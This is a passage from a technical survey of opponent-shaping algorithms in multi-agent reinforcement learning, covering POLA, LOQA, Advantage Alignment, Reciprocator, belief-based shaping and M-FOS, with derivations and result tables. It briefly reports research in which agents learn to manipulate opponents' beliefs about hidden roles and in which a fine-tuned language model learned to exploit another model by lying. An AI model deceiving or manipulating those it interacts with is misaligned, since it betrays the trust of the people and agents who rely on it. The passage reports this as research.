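"Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" proves that ideal POLA is invariant to the encoding, meaning that if two starting points have the same pair of policies, the updated policies are also the same. Replacing the opponent's weights with others that produce the same behaviour changes neither V₂ nor the penalty, because both depend only on how the two agents behave. The inner problem therefore yields the same predicted behaviour, so the outer problem has the same returns and penalties, and its solution is the same policy. A shaper can therefore use any encoding for its opponent model,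 provided the model behaves as the opponent does.

The proof assumes that each problem has a single best solution. If several solutions tied, the update would be undetermined unless they were all weights for the same policy.

In the scalar game, behaviour is the number θ₂ itself, so half the squared change in θ₂ can serve as D. With β for β_in, the inner problem gives

θ₂′ = (θ₁ + βθ₂)/(1 + β)

The predicted opponent responds to θ₁ at the rate 1/(1 + β), which does not depend on c. The shaper settles at θ₁ = 1/(1 + β). With β = 1, it settles at 0.5 and earns 0.375 for every value of c.

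The response rate cannot exceed 1, because the predicted opponent moves at most as far as its best response. The shaper therefore cannot overshoot as LOLA did when it earned −1.5 with α = 3. With the correct payoffs, ideal POLA always earns between 0 and 0.5 here.

POLA is still vulnerable to mistakes about the opponent's payoffs. If the opponent's payoff contains −θ₁θ₂ instead of the θ₁θ₂ that the shaper assumes, a POLA shaper with β = 1 earns −0.625, the same as LOLA did.

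POLA also keeps LOLA's assumption that the opponent treats the shaper as fixed, so two POLA agents mispredict each other's updates. COLA addresses this inconsistency, but it works with gradients in weight space, so its updates depend on how the policy is parameterized.

### Outer POLA and POLA-DiCE

Solving the two problems exactly is usually intractable, so Zhao and colleagues developed two approximations.

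Outer POLA is for games with an exact formula for the return. It replaces the inner problem with an ordinary gradient step by the opponent, as in LOLA. For the outer problem, it improves a candidate policy in small steps, recalculating the opponent's predicted step each time, until the candidate stops changing. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over all situations with equal weight.

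This makes the update largely insensitive to how the shaper encodes its own policy, but the opponent's predicted step is still taken in weights. In the scalar game, outer POLA settles at αc², as LOLA does.

POLA-DiCE is for games in which the agent has to estimate returns from rollouts. Each update proceeds as follows:

1. The shaper makes a copy of its current policy, which serves as the candidate.
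2. It resets the predicted opponent to the opponent's current policy, then improves that prediction by K gradient steps on the inner problem. Every step uses a new batch of simulated episodes.
3. It simulates another batch between the candidate and the predicted opponent, then improves the candidate by one step, differentiating back through all K opponent steps.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken M outer steps, then adopts the candidate.

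With one outer step and no penalties, this is LOLA with the *DiCE* estimator. The result approaches ideal POLA only as the number of steps grows. In the scalar game with β = 1 and inner steps of size 0.1, the shaper's resting point depends on K:

| Inner steps K | θ₁ at rest, c = 1 | θ₁ at rest, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

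One inner step gives LOLA's fourfold difference between the two encodings. The difference is still large after two steps and nearly gone after ten.

Zhao and colleagues used only two inner steps and 200 outer steps in most of their POLA-DiCE experiments. Each extra inner step uses memory, because the program must store the calculation to differentiate through it, which leaves less room for large batches. They also tried to save rollouts by reusing the same batch for several steps. When they did this for the outer steps, agents learned to reciprocate much less consistently.

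In the prisoner's dilemma with full history, one policy update takes 1.2 million simulated episodes, or 60 million rounds. Each update has 200 outer steps, each outer step needs three batches of 2,000 episodes, and each episode lasts 50 rounds.

### The 2022 experiments

Zhao and colleagues first compared LOLA and outer POLA using policies that remember one round. They varied the game's difficulty through a factor f. A player who cooperates loses 1 and adds f/2 to both players' rewards. The game is a dilemma when f lies between 1 and 2, and f = 4/3 gives the LOLA paper's payoffs apart from scale. The reciprocity threshold derived earlier implies that cooperating benefits a player only if the opponent's r exceeds (2 − f)/f, which is 0.5 at f = 4/3 and 0.82 at f = 1.1.

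The table gives the average probability of cooperating at f = 4/3, over 20 runs and both agents.

| Method and encoding | Opening round | Both cooperated | It alone cooperated | It alone defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, usual | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, altered | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
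| Outer POLA, usual | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, altered | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

With the usual encoding, LOLA learned a strategy closer to tit-for-tat than outer POLA did, but it failed with the other two encodings. Outer POLA sustained cooperation with all three, although it punished defection less reliably with a neural network.

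The gap was wider at f = 1.1. LOLA with a neural network almost never cooperated in any situation, while outer POLA with a network cooperated in the opening round with probability 0.94. But outer POLA was not fully invariant. With the altered encoding, that probability fell to 0.60, and the agents often failed to resume cooperation after a defection.

In the second experiment, f was 1.33 and the agents could use the whole history of play. Their policies were recurrent networks, which carry information forward from round to round. Pairs of LOLA agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to defect constantly. POLA agents cooperated with each other almost all the time and defected with high probability against a fixed program that always defects.

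POLA agents also came close to the best cooperative score in the Coin Game, about one third of a point per move, and again stopped cooperating against an opponent that always defected. LOLA agents learned to take every coin. Zhao and colleagues tried eight inner step sizes for LOLA in each of these settings, so one bad choice of step size is unlikely to explain its failure.

These results showed that LOLA's weakness with neural networks came partly from its dependence on how policies are encoded. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar opponents, because the agents trained with partners that used the same method, and the only other opponent tested was one that always defects. POLA was also slower to train than LOQA. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) reports training times in the Coin Game of 8 hours for POLA and 2 for LOQA.

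### POLA with an opponent model

Souly and colleagues list POLA among the methods that assume access to other agents' parameters. This is true of the basic algorithm, but Zhao and colleagues also tested a version, POLA-OM, in which each agent observes only the opponent's actions. As in LOLA with opponent modelling, each agent fits a model to the opponent's actions in real episodes. It then uses the model as the opponent in simulated rollouts.

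A separate experiment varied only the encoding of the opponent model. The agents used ordinary five-number policies in the one-round-memory game, and their opponent models matched the other player's behaviour perfectly.

LOLA cooperated in the opening round with probability 0.93 when the model had the usual encoding, 0.97 when it was a neural network, and 0.08 when it had an altered encoding similar to the earlier one. For a version of POLA with 100 to 200 inner steps, the probabilities were 0.97, 0.97 and 0.85. LOLA's success with a neural network shows that a poor match between model and weights does not always cause failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the opponent's predicted step usually points towards defection in every situation, which makes it less sensitive to the encoding than the shaper's own step.

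When POLA-OM learned its opponent model from sampled play, it performed about as well as POLA with access to the opponent's weights in the full-history prisoner's dilemma. It reciprocated slightly less in the Coin Game. That result required four inner steps instead of two and a stronger inner penalty, which made the update less sensitive to the model's encoding.

POLA-OM therefore removes the need to see the opponent's weights or policy, but its other requirements remain.

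| Knowledge or data | POLA with weight access | POLA-OM |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's weights | Required | Replaced by a fitted model |
| Opponent's rewards | Required | Required |
| Opponent's learning rule and step length | Assumed | Assumed |
| Rules of the game | Required for simulation | Required for simulation |
| Real episodes to fit the model, per round of updates | None | 400,000 |
| Simulated episodes per policy update | 1.2 million | 1.2 million (prisoner's dilemma), 2 million (Coin Game) |

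POLA uses the opponent's rewards in V₂, which the inner problem maximises. POLA-OM also trains a separate network on those rewards to estimate the opponent's future return. As with LOLA, a model fitted to the opponent's actions cannot replace the rewards.

The shaper also still assumes that the opponent learns naively, and that β_in and the inner steps correctly describe how far it moves. Invariance to the encoding does not help in choosing these settings. If V₂ in the scalar game is multiplied by k, the predicted response rate changes from 1/(1 + β) to k/(k + β), so a suitable β depends on the scale of the opponent's payoffs. When Lee and colleagues adapted POLA to four matrix games, they rescaled its step sizes and penalty to fit the range of payoffs in each game.

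Like LOLA with the *DiCE* estimator, POLA-DiCE needs a simulator because the real opponent cannot play as its predicted future self. If the shaper tried out its candidate policies in real play, the opponent would also learn from them, and any losses would count. The simulation needs the rules of the game, both players' rewards, and a model that can choose the opponent's action in any situation. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the rules were known, although they note that a learned model of the environment could in principle replace them.

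### Why a single short lifetime is not enough

POLA-OM fits its model to 400,000 real episodes, or 20 million rounds of play, for one set of POLA updates. A lifetime in the matrix-game tournaments of Lee and colleagues has 1,000 rounds, so this data would take up 20,000 lifetimes. Zhao and colleagues also collect the data while the opponent's policy stays fixed, whereas a learning opponent in the tournaments changes its policy after every 20-round episode.

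Twenty rounds reveal little about a policy. If the opponent cooperates half the time and the 19 rounds after the opening are spread evenly over the four situations, the estimated probability of cooperation in each situation has a standard error of about 0.23. To infer the learning rule, a shaper would have to compare estimates from successive episodes. The difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.32, so the shaper could detect only a very large learning step.

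The sample can also omit the most useful situations. If both players cooperate throughout, the record doesn't show how the opponent reacts to defection, which the shaper needs to know to predict the effect of changing its own policy. The shaper could defect to find out, but the opponent might then stop cooperating.

More rounds would not necessarily reveal the opponent's rewards. Constant defection, for example, is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma and with many other payoffs.

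In small matrix games, exact formulas can replace the simulated rollouts. The version Lee and colleagues entered in their tournaments builds on outer POLA. It fits a table of five probabilities to the opponent's actions, taking 50 gradient steps after the first episode and one after each later episode. It then takes up to 5,000 steps on the shaper's own problem without playing another round. It still receives both players' payoffs and assumes a naive opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, it finished fifth of nine, behind LOLA with an opponent model.

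## LOQA, Advantage Alignment and belief-based shaping: a model of the opponent's choices

LOQA ("learning with opponent Q-learning awareness") models how the opponent chooses actions, rather than differentiating through its weights or learning updates. Aghajohari and colleagues assume that the opponent favours actions with high action values, which are the returns it expects from them. Those returns depend partly on how the shaper will respond, so the shaper can influence the opponent's choices by changing its responses. In the general shaping formula, the opponent's action values take the place of its weights.

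### The softmax assumption

LOQA assumes that the opponent picks actions by a softmax over its action values. A softmax exponentiates each value and divides by the total, which turns the values into probabilities:

π₂(a | s) = exp Q₂(s, a) / Σ exp Q₂(s, a′)

Suppose cooperating is worth 2 to the opponent and defecting is worth 3. The formula then gives a 27% chance of cooperation. LOLA's payoffs produce the same gap of 1 if the shaper ignores what the opponent does. If the shaper instead becomes 75 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the round after a defection, the opponent loses 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 in that round. Defecting is then worth only 1.5, and the chance of cooperation rises to 62%.

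This model has no step size, because it assumes the opponent's policy adjusts fully once its values change. But it fixes how strongly the opponent reacts to a difference in values. If the real opponent divided its values by 10 before the softmax, its chance of cooperation would rise only from 47.5% to 51%. The units of the payoffs matter for the same reason. Counting prison terms in months instead of years multiplies every value by 12, so LOQA predicts different behaviour in the same game.

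The table shows how several kinds of opponent would respond to the punishment above and to a milder one that lowers the value of defecting only to 2.1. Cooperating is worth 2 throughout.

| Chance of cooperation | Defecting worth 3 | Worth 2.1 | Worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over values, as LOQA assumes | 26.9% | 47.5% | 62.2% |
| Softmax over values divided by 10 | 47.5% | 49.8% | 51.2% |
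| Always takes the more valuable action | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Naive learner that starts at 26.9%, after one step of size 1 | 23.2% | 26.5% | 28.9% |
| The same naive learner after many steps | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 100% |

Under the milder punishment, defecting is still the better action, so a naive learner continues towards constant defection, although LOQA predicts a gain of 21 percentage points. With the stronger punishment, LOQA overestimates the immediate effect on a naive learner and underestimates the eventual one.

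The assumption holds only approximately even in LOQA's own experiments. A LOQA agent samples its actions from a separate policy network trained by gradient steps, not from a softmax over its action values. The method probably works there because the policy network still tends to move towards the more valuable action.

### From rollouts to the update

LOQA estimates the opponent's values and uses them as follows:

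1. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies.
2. For each action the opponent took, the shaper adds up the discounted rewards the opponent received from that round onwards. The total, Q̂₂, is an estimate of what the action was worth to the opponent.
3. The shaper differentiates Q̂₂ with respect to its own parameters θ₁. It can do this because the opponent's later rewards depend on the shaper's later actions, whose probabilities it knows.
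4. It puts the estimate into the softmax to obtain an approximate opponent policy.
5. It adds this policy to its usual update.

The approximate policy in step 4 is

π̂₂(a₂ | s) = exp Q̂₂(s, a₂) / [exp Q̂₂(s, a₂) + Σ exp Q₂(s, a′)]

where a₂ is the action the opponent took and the sum covers the other actions. A value network supplies Q₂ for those. As Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, only Q̂₂ contributes a gradient. The rollout shows how the shaper's behaviour affected the opponent's rewards after the action it took, but contains no such information about the alternatives.

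LOQA builds on an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates returns. With A₁ for the shaper's advantage in each round, the LOQA gradient is

E[ Σₜ A₁(t) · ∇(log π₁(a₁ | s) + log π̂₂(a₂ | s)) ]

The first logarithm gives the ordinary update, which makes the shaper's successful actions more likely. LOQA adds the second, which changes the shaper's later behaviour so that the opponent's action in a round brings the opponent more reward if the round went well for the shaper, and less if it went badly.

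The gradient of the second logarithm equals (1 − π̂₂) · ∇Q̂₂. In the example, the modeled probability of defection is 73%, so an observed defection gets a weight of 0.27 and an observed cooperation gets 0.73. When an action's modeled probability is close to 1, its weight is close to zero, because a small change in value would barely affect the choice.

None of these steps requires the shaper to run the opponent's network or simulate its future policy. LOQA also avoids the mixed second derivative that makes LOLA's estimates noisy.

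### What LOQA still needs

LOQA needs less information than LOLA or POLA, but several requirements remain.

- The opponent's rewards: Q̂₂ is a sum of these rewards.
- The opponent's action values: the published method uses the opponent's true value function for the actions it did not take. Aghajohari and colleagues write that the shaper's own estimate can replace it, but learning that estimate also requires the opponent's rewards.
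- Self-play training: the agent trains against itself in symmetric games, which gives it access to both players' rewards and values.
- A buffer of past agents: in the Coin Game, the training program saves a copy of the agent every 10 updates, keeps up to 10,000 copies, and draws opponents from them at random.
- Large batches: each update in the prisoner's dilemma uses 2,048 episodes of 50 rounds, and training takes 4,500 updates, or about 9.2 million episodes. For the Coin Game, the main text gives a batch size of 8,192 and the appendix gives 512. Even the smaller figure amounts to about 3.1 million episodes over 6,000 updates.

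The finished policy needs none of this and acts only on what it observes in the game. A shaper that keeps learning during deployment does need it, because methods of this kind use information about the opponent at every policy update, as Lee and colleagues point out.

### LOQA's results from 2024

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat, but the policy became less likely to retaliate after long training. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this to the rollouts, which contained few defections to learn from once both agents always cooperated.

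In the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per move against each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, LOQA lost 0.05 and POLA lost 0.03. The main text gives LOQA's training time as 2 hours, a quarter of POLA's, but the appendix gives 15 minutes. Removing either self-play or the buffer of past agents made LOQA somewhat less cooperative with itself and easier for an opponent that always defects to exploit.

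Larger grids make retaliation harder to discover, because a player must make several moves to reach the other's coin. Aghajohari and colleagues set a threshold that required both cooperation in self-play and resistance to constant defection. With three runs per method, LOQA always passed on grids up to 6 × 6 and failed once on 7 × 7. POLA and M-FOS never passed on any grid larger than 3 × 3. LOQA also reached the easier thresholds at least 10 times faster. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because the researchers enlarged its batches for these tests but kept the published settings for the other two methods.

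The main limitation given in the LOQA paper is that the method cannot shape opponents whose behaviour does not follow an internal action-value function. It also requires a discrete set of actions. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, add that LOQA had been shown to shape only other LOQA agents in self-play. LOQA and its successor, Advantage Alignment, later failed the reproduction checks of Lee and colleagues, who excluded both from the 2026 tournaments.

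### Deriving Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment reduces LOQA's extra term to a product of advantages. Duque and colleagues assume that each agent tries to maximise its own return and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). The inverse temperature β, which LOQA fixes at 1, sets how strongly the agent reacts to differences in value.

The derivation starts from LOQA's extra term, A₁(t) · ∇ log π̂₂, and has three steps:

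1. Ignore the softmax denominator. The logarithm of the opponent's policy is then βQ₂, so the term becomes β · A₁(t) · ∇Q₂.
2. Split Q₂ into the opponent's immediate reward and its discounted return from later rounds, and keep the gradient of the later part. By the standard policy gradient formula, this is a discounted sum of A₂(k) · ∇ log π₁(k) over all later rounds k, where A₂ is the opponent's advantage.
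3. Each pair of rounds now contributes the shaper's advantage in the earlier round times the opponent's advantage in the later one. Collect all the terms that share the same later round.

The result is an ordinary policy gradient in which the shaper replaces its own advantage with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · H(t) · A₂(t), where H(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k

H is a discounted tally of how well earlier rounds went for the shaper. The shaper reinforces actions that benefit the opponent when H is positive and discourages them when H is negative, which produces reciprocity similar to tit-for-tat.

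For example, take a shaper that cooperates half the time in the prisoner's dilemma with LOLA's payoffs. Counting only the current round, cooperating earns it 0.5 less than its average behaviour and earns the opponent 1 more. With γ = 1, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + βH:

| Earlier rounds, H | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good for the shaper, +1 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Bad for the shaper, −1 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

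With β = 1, the shaper learns to cooperate after a good history and defect after a bad one, but with β = 0.1 it moves towards defection after both. The right β also depends on the units of the payoffs, because multiplying all payoffs by 10 multiplies A₁ by 10 but the product of advantages by 100.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as Advantage Alignment's, except for the weight (1 − π̂₂), which Advantage Alignment loses by ignoring the denominator. Advantage Alignment therefore still applies shaping when the opponent's choice is almost certain. Duque and colleagues also show that LOLA's update contains similar products of advantages, under a strong condition on how the opponent's policy is encoded.

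### Whose advantages, and where they come from

Advantage Alignment needs the opponent's advantages as well as the shaper's, so the shaper trains a second critic on the opponent's rewards to estimate them. Like LOQA, the method requires the opponent's rewards, but it does not differentiate through returns. Duque and colleagues tested it in a negotiation game where players normally know only their own valuations of the items, but they made all valuations public. They wrote that access to the opponent's value function would otherwise have given their agents an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

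They also prove that the alignment term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The term therefore preserves good equilibria, but it also can't move agents out of constant mutual defection, which is an equilibrium too. It has to take effect earlier in training, before the agents settle there.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, argue that errors in the critics help at that stage. With a perfect critic, the shaper's past advantages would average zero. But while policies are improving, critics lag behind and underestimate returns, so outcomes look better than expected and H is positive on average. This rewards actions that help the other agents, regardless of how those agents have behaved. If βγ times the average H equals 1, this is equivalent to training on the sum of everyone's rewards. Part of the method's success may come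 from a temporary bias towards cooperation, which fades as the critics become more accurate.

### Uses in larger games and with language models

With more than two agents, the alignment term sums the advantages of all the other agents. Duque and colleagues first tested this in Commons Harvest, where seven agents collect apples that stop growing back if the agents take too many. Five copies of the trained agent, playing alongside two exploiters, got a normalised score of 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best baseline. However, the 1.63 comes from the best of 10 training runs.

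The 2026 study applied the method to InvestESG, a simulation of climate investment with five companies and three investors by default. The researchers first multiplied the effectiveness of spending on climate mitigation by 70, because the original simulation did not behave like a social dilemma. Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, with less spending on mitigation and the same final climate risk. PPO agents trained on everyone's summed rewards found good policies only in versions with up to two companies and two investors. In all these experiments, a central training program had access to every agent's rewards.

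In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made several families of language models greedy in three games, even though some began by cooperating. They then used Advantage Alignment to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024.

Value networks are often unreliable in language model training, so the researchers estimated advantages from groups of games with the same random events. They subtracted the average return of the other games in the group from each game's return. To vary the opponents, they sometimes replaced the current agent's partner with an earlier version of the agent.

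One of the games, Trust-and-Split, tests honesty as well as reciprocity. Two players privately draw rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends a message and then proposes how many coins to take. The best joint strategy is to report hands truthfully and give the coins to the player who values them more.

Pairs of Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 points per round in this game. Pairs trained to maximise their joint reward averaged 49.9, and greedy pairs averaged 27.5. Against greedy agents, Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 and their opponents earned 30.0. The agents trained on joint reward earned only 17.5 against greedy agents, while their opponents earned 50.6.

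The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version three times. The table gives the average reward per round in self-play. Split No-Comm is a similar bargaining game without messages, in which greedy pairs earn 82.5.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
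| No comparison within groups | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Removing the alignment term led to greedy play in every game. The other two components each mattered mainly in one game.

Piche and colleagues also froze agents trained with Advantage Alignment and had new agents learn to play against them by ordinary reinforcement learning. The new agents learned to cooperate. When the fixed opponent was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to low reasoning effort, a new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which hand had won. This is stronger evidence than self-play that a policy trained with full access to rewards can later influence a naive learner without that access.

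Training sometimes failed. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. With another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text, although the researchers had not tuned the settings for that model.

### Reciprocator: rewarding the shaper for reciprocity

Reciprocator, a method by Zhou and colleagues, gives the shaper an extra reward for returning favours and harms, and trains it with an ordinary learning algorithm. It contains no model of how the opponent chooses or learns.

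The extra reward depends on influence. The shaper's influence on the opponent, I₁→₂, is the opponent's expected return given both players' actions, minus the average it would have expected across the actions the shaper might have taken. I₂→₁ measures the opponent's influence on the shaper in the same way. The shaper keeps a running balance:

B(t) = B(t−1) + I₂→₁(t) − I₁→₂(t)

Its extra reward in each round is B(t−1) · I₁→₂(t). The reward is positive when the shaper helps an opponent that has helped it, or harms one that has harmed it. Subtracting I₁→₂ from the balance keeps the shaper from reciprocating the same favour or injury endlessly.

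Suppose again that both players cooperate half the time. If the opponent cooperates, it raises the shaper's return by 1 compared with the opponent's average behaviour, so the balance becomes 1. If the shaper cooperates in the next round, it loses 0.5 compared with its own average but gains an extra reward of 1 × 1 = 1, for a net gain of 0.5. Advantage Alignment gave the same net gain in its example because it also multiplies a record of the past by the current effect on the opponent. However, Reciprocator's record counts only the part of the outcome that the opponent's actions caused, while Advantage Alignment's counts every round that went better than expected for the shaper, whatever the reason.

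Reciprocator needs the opponent's rewards to estimate influence, but it does not use the opponent's weights, learning rule or step size. Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent can observe the full game state, all actions and all rewards. In the matrix games, the version Lee and colleagues tested also received the opponent's policy.

In the prisoner's dilemma with exact returns, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −1.06. Both scores are close to what steady cooperation earns. Against M-FOS, the Reciprocator averaged −1.06 and M-FOS averaged −0.98, which is only a small advantage for M-FOS.

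With sampled play, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Influence measures departures from expected behaviour, so once a naive learner cooperates every time, its cooperation no longer counts as a favour. The extra reward shrinks, and the Reciprocator starts to defect. The opponent defects in response, which restores the incentive to reciprocate. Zhou and colleagues also note that they set the weight of the extra reward by hand, and that the agent maximises its return within each episode and does not directly measure whether its reciprocity changes the opponent over time.

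In the 2026 tournaments, Reciprocator had the best score in Chicken, finished seventh of nine in the prisoner's dilemma, and came last in the Coin Game and in Stag Hunt, where two players earn the most by hunting a stag together but can safely hunt hares alone. Lee and colleagues used the released code because the published formula failed their checks, and they flagged the method's Coin Game reproduction as doubtful.

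### Shaping a belief instead of weights

In the belief-based method of Sane and colleagues, D-BOS, the shaper tries to influence what other players believe about its hidden role. An example is Avalon, a game in which spies pose as loyal team members. The opponent's internal state is then a short list of probabilities, one for each possible role, and Bayes' rule gives the update:

new belief in role z ∝ old belief in role z × probability that a player in role z would take the observed action

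Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 50% chance that the shaper is a spy. The shaper takes an action that spies choose 60% of the time and loyal players 20% of the time, so the belief rises to 75%. If spies chose that action only 40% of the time, the belief would rise to 67%. The shaper can calculate how its policy affects this belief because the policy determines those probabilities.

D-BOS follows the belief through k such updates. A critic trained on the shaper's own rewards estimates how good the resulting beliefs are for the shaper, and the method differentiates that estimate with respect to the shaper's policy. Depending on the game, the shaper may learn to reveal its role or conceal it. D-BOS does not need the opponent's weights, rewards or step size.

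Belief-based shaping needs a correct model of how the opponent forms beliefs. The calculation assumes the opponent reasons approximately by Bayes' rule and knows how players in each role behave. In the experiments, all agents shared one policy network that took the role as an input, which made this assumption easier to satisfy than it would be with an unfamiliar opponent. The shaper must also estimate what the opponent can see. If the shaper's log-probabilities are wrong by at most ε in each round, the total error in the predicted beliefs over k rounds is at most 2kε. The bound on the gradient error grows with the square of k and rises sharply when the opponent is nearly certain about the role.

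Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with PPO and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), which rewards deception at every step. In the grid game Rescue-the-General, one team tries to eliminate a general before another team can rescue them. The version of the Coin Game used here has four players and hidden roles. The table gives means and standard errors.

| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Coin Game, return |
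|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, k = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, k = 1, separate estimate of each observer's view | 0.557 ± 0.048 | | |

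The clearest gain came in Avalon, when the shaper estimated each observer's view separately. In the other two games, the best D-BOS result was within the margin of error of PPO's. Performance in Rescue-the-General collapsed at k = 5, which fits the prediction that errors accumulate over longer look-aheads.

The tests used only opponents that had trained alongside the shaper, so they do not show whether the method works against opponents it has not trained with. Sane and colleagues also left out LOLA, Advantage Alignment and M-FOS because of the computation they require, so it remains unknown whether shaping beliefs works better than shaping weights or action values in these games.

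## M-FOS and Shaper: learning to shape over many practice lifetimes

M-FOS ("model-free opponent shaping") treats the opponent's learning as part of the environment and learns to shape it by trial and error over many practice lifetimes. Shaper, a later method, does the same with a simpler agent.

### The meta-game

Lu and colleagues describe shaping as a meta-game in which each step is a full episode of the underlying game.

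- State: the policies both players used in the last episode.
- Action: the policy the shaper will use for the whole of the next episode.
- Reward: the shaper's return in that episode.
- Transition: the opponent's update between episodes, by whatever rule it uses.

A meta-policy with parameters ω chooses the shaper's policy for each episode. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Both players start with random policies.
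2. They play an episode.
3. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule, and the meta-policy chooses a new policy for the shaper.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the lifetime ends, after 100 episodes in the matrix games.
5. The training program changes ω to increase the shaper's total return over the lifetime, then resets the opponent and starts again.

The gradient of the total return shows why M-FOS needs no higher-order derivatives. The probability of a lifetime is a product of the meta-policy's choices and the opponent's updates. Only the meta-policy's choices depend directly on ω, so the opponent's updates drop out when the logarithm of that product is differentiated. Write φ₁(t) for the shaper's policy in episode t, o(t) for what the meta-policy observes beforehand, and R₁(k) for the shaper's return in episode k. The gradient is then

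E[ Σₜ ∇ log π_ω(φ₁(t) | o(t)) · (R₁(t) + R₁(t+1) + … + R₁(T)) ]

where T is the last episode. The formula contains no derivative of the opponent's learning rule. It also credits each choice with all later returns, so a policy that costs the shaper something now can pay off 50 episodes later. Lu and colleagues trained some meta-policies with PPO and others with a genetic algorithm, which tests many random variations of ω and keeps the best, without any gradient.

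The scalar game from the LOLA section shows the value of a longer horizon. The shaper's payoff is θ₂ − θ₁²/2, and the opponent moves θ₂ towards θ₁. Suppose the opponent starts at 0 and its real step size is 0.1. Raising θ₁ by one unit in one episode raises θ₂ by 0.1 in the next episode, 0.09 in the one after, and so on. With k episodes still to come, these increases total 1 − 0.9ᵏ, and the best value of θ₁ in the current episode equals that total.

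| Episodes still to come | Best θ₁ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

LOLA with the correct step size settles at θ₁ = 0.1, which is the best choice only when one episode remains. Over 100 episodes, holding θ₁ at 0.1 earns an average of 0.09 per episode, while the best plan earns 0.43 and the best fixed value, 0.9, earns 0.41. A shaper could find that fixed value by trying different values over many lifetimes, without knowing the opponent's payoff or step size.

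The strategy a shaper learns is correct only for the opponent it practised against. The next table shows what a shaper that learned to hold θ₁ at 0.9 would earn against other opponents over 100 episodes.

| Opponent met after training | Average return per episode |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.41 |
| Step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Payoff contains −θ₁θ₂ instead of θ₁θ₂ | −1.22 |

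A shaper that can observe the opponent's response could notice the difference and adapt, but only if it learned how to react during training. COALA-PG and related methods therefore train the agent against varied opponents, so that it learns to infer from the history of play which kind it faces.

### What M-FOS observes

In the matrix games, the meta-policy takes both players' policies from the previous episode and outputs the shaper's next policy. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the input is ten probabilities and the output is five. A small network with one hidden layer is enough. It needs no memory because the opponents in these experiments update using only the two current policies, so the ten numbers contain everything that determines the next update except the update rule itself.

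This input is unavailable to a player that sees only its opponent's moves, and it becomes impractical when a policy is a neural network with thousands of weights. In the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues therefore gave M-FOS records of play instead. One recurrent network reads the batch of games from the last episode and produces a short vector. A second recurrent network receives this vector and chooses the moves in the next episode. This second network's memory resets after every episode, while the vector carries information from one episode to the next. According to Lee and colleagues, the records include both players' rewards, so this version still uses the opponent's rewards but no longer needs its policy.

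### The 2022 results

The table gives average rewards per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each player −1 and mutual defection −2. M-MAML is a comparison method that learns a good starting policy and then improves it by gradient steps.

| Opponent | M-FOS | Opponent facing M-FOS | LOLA | Opponent facing LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.30 | −1.52 |
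| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 | −1.04 | −1.15 |

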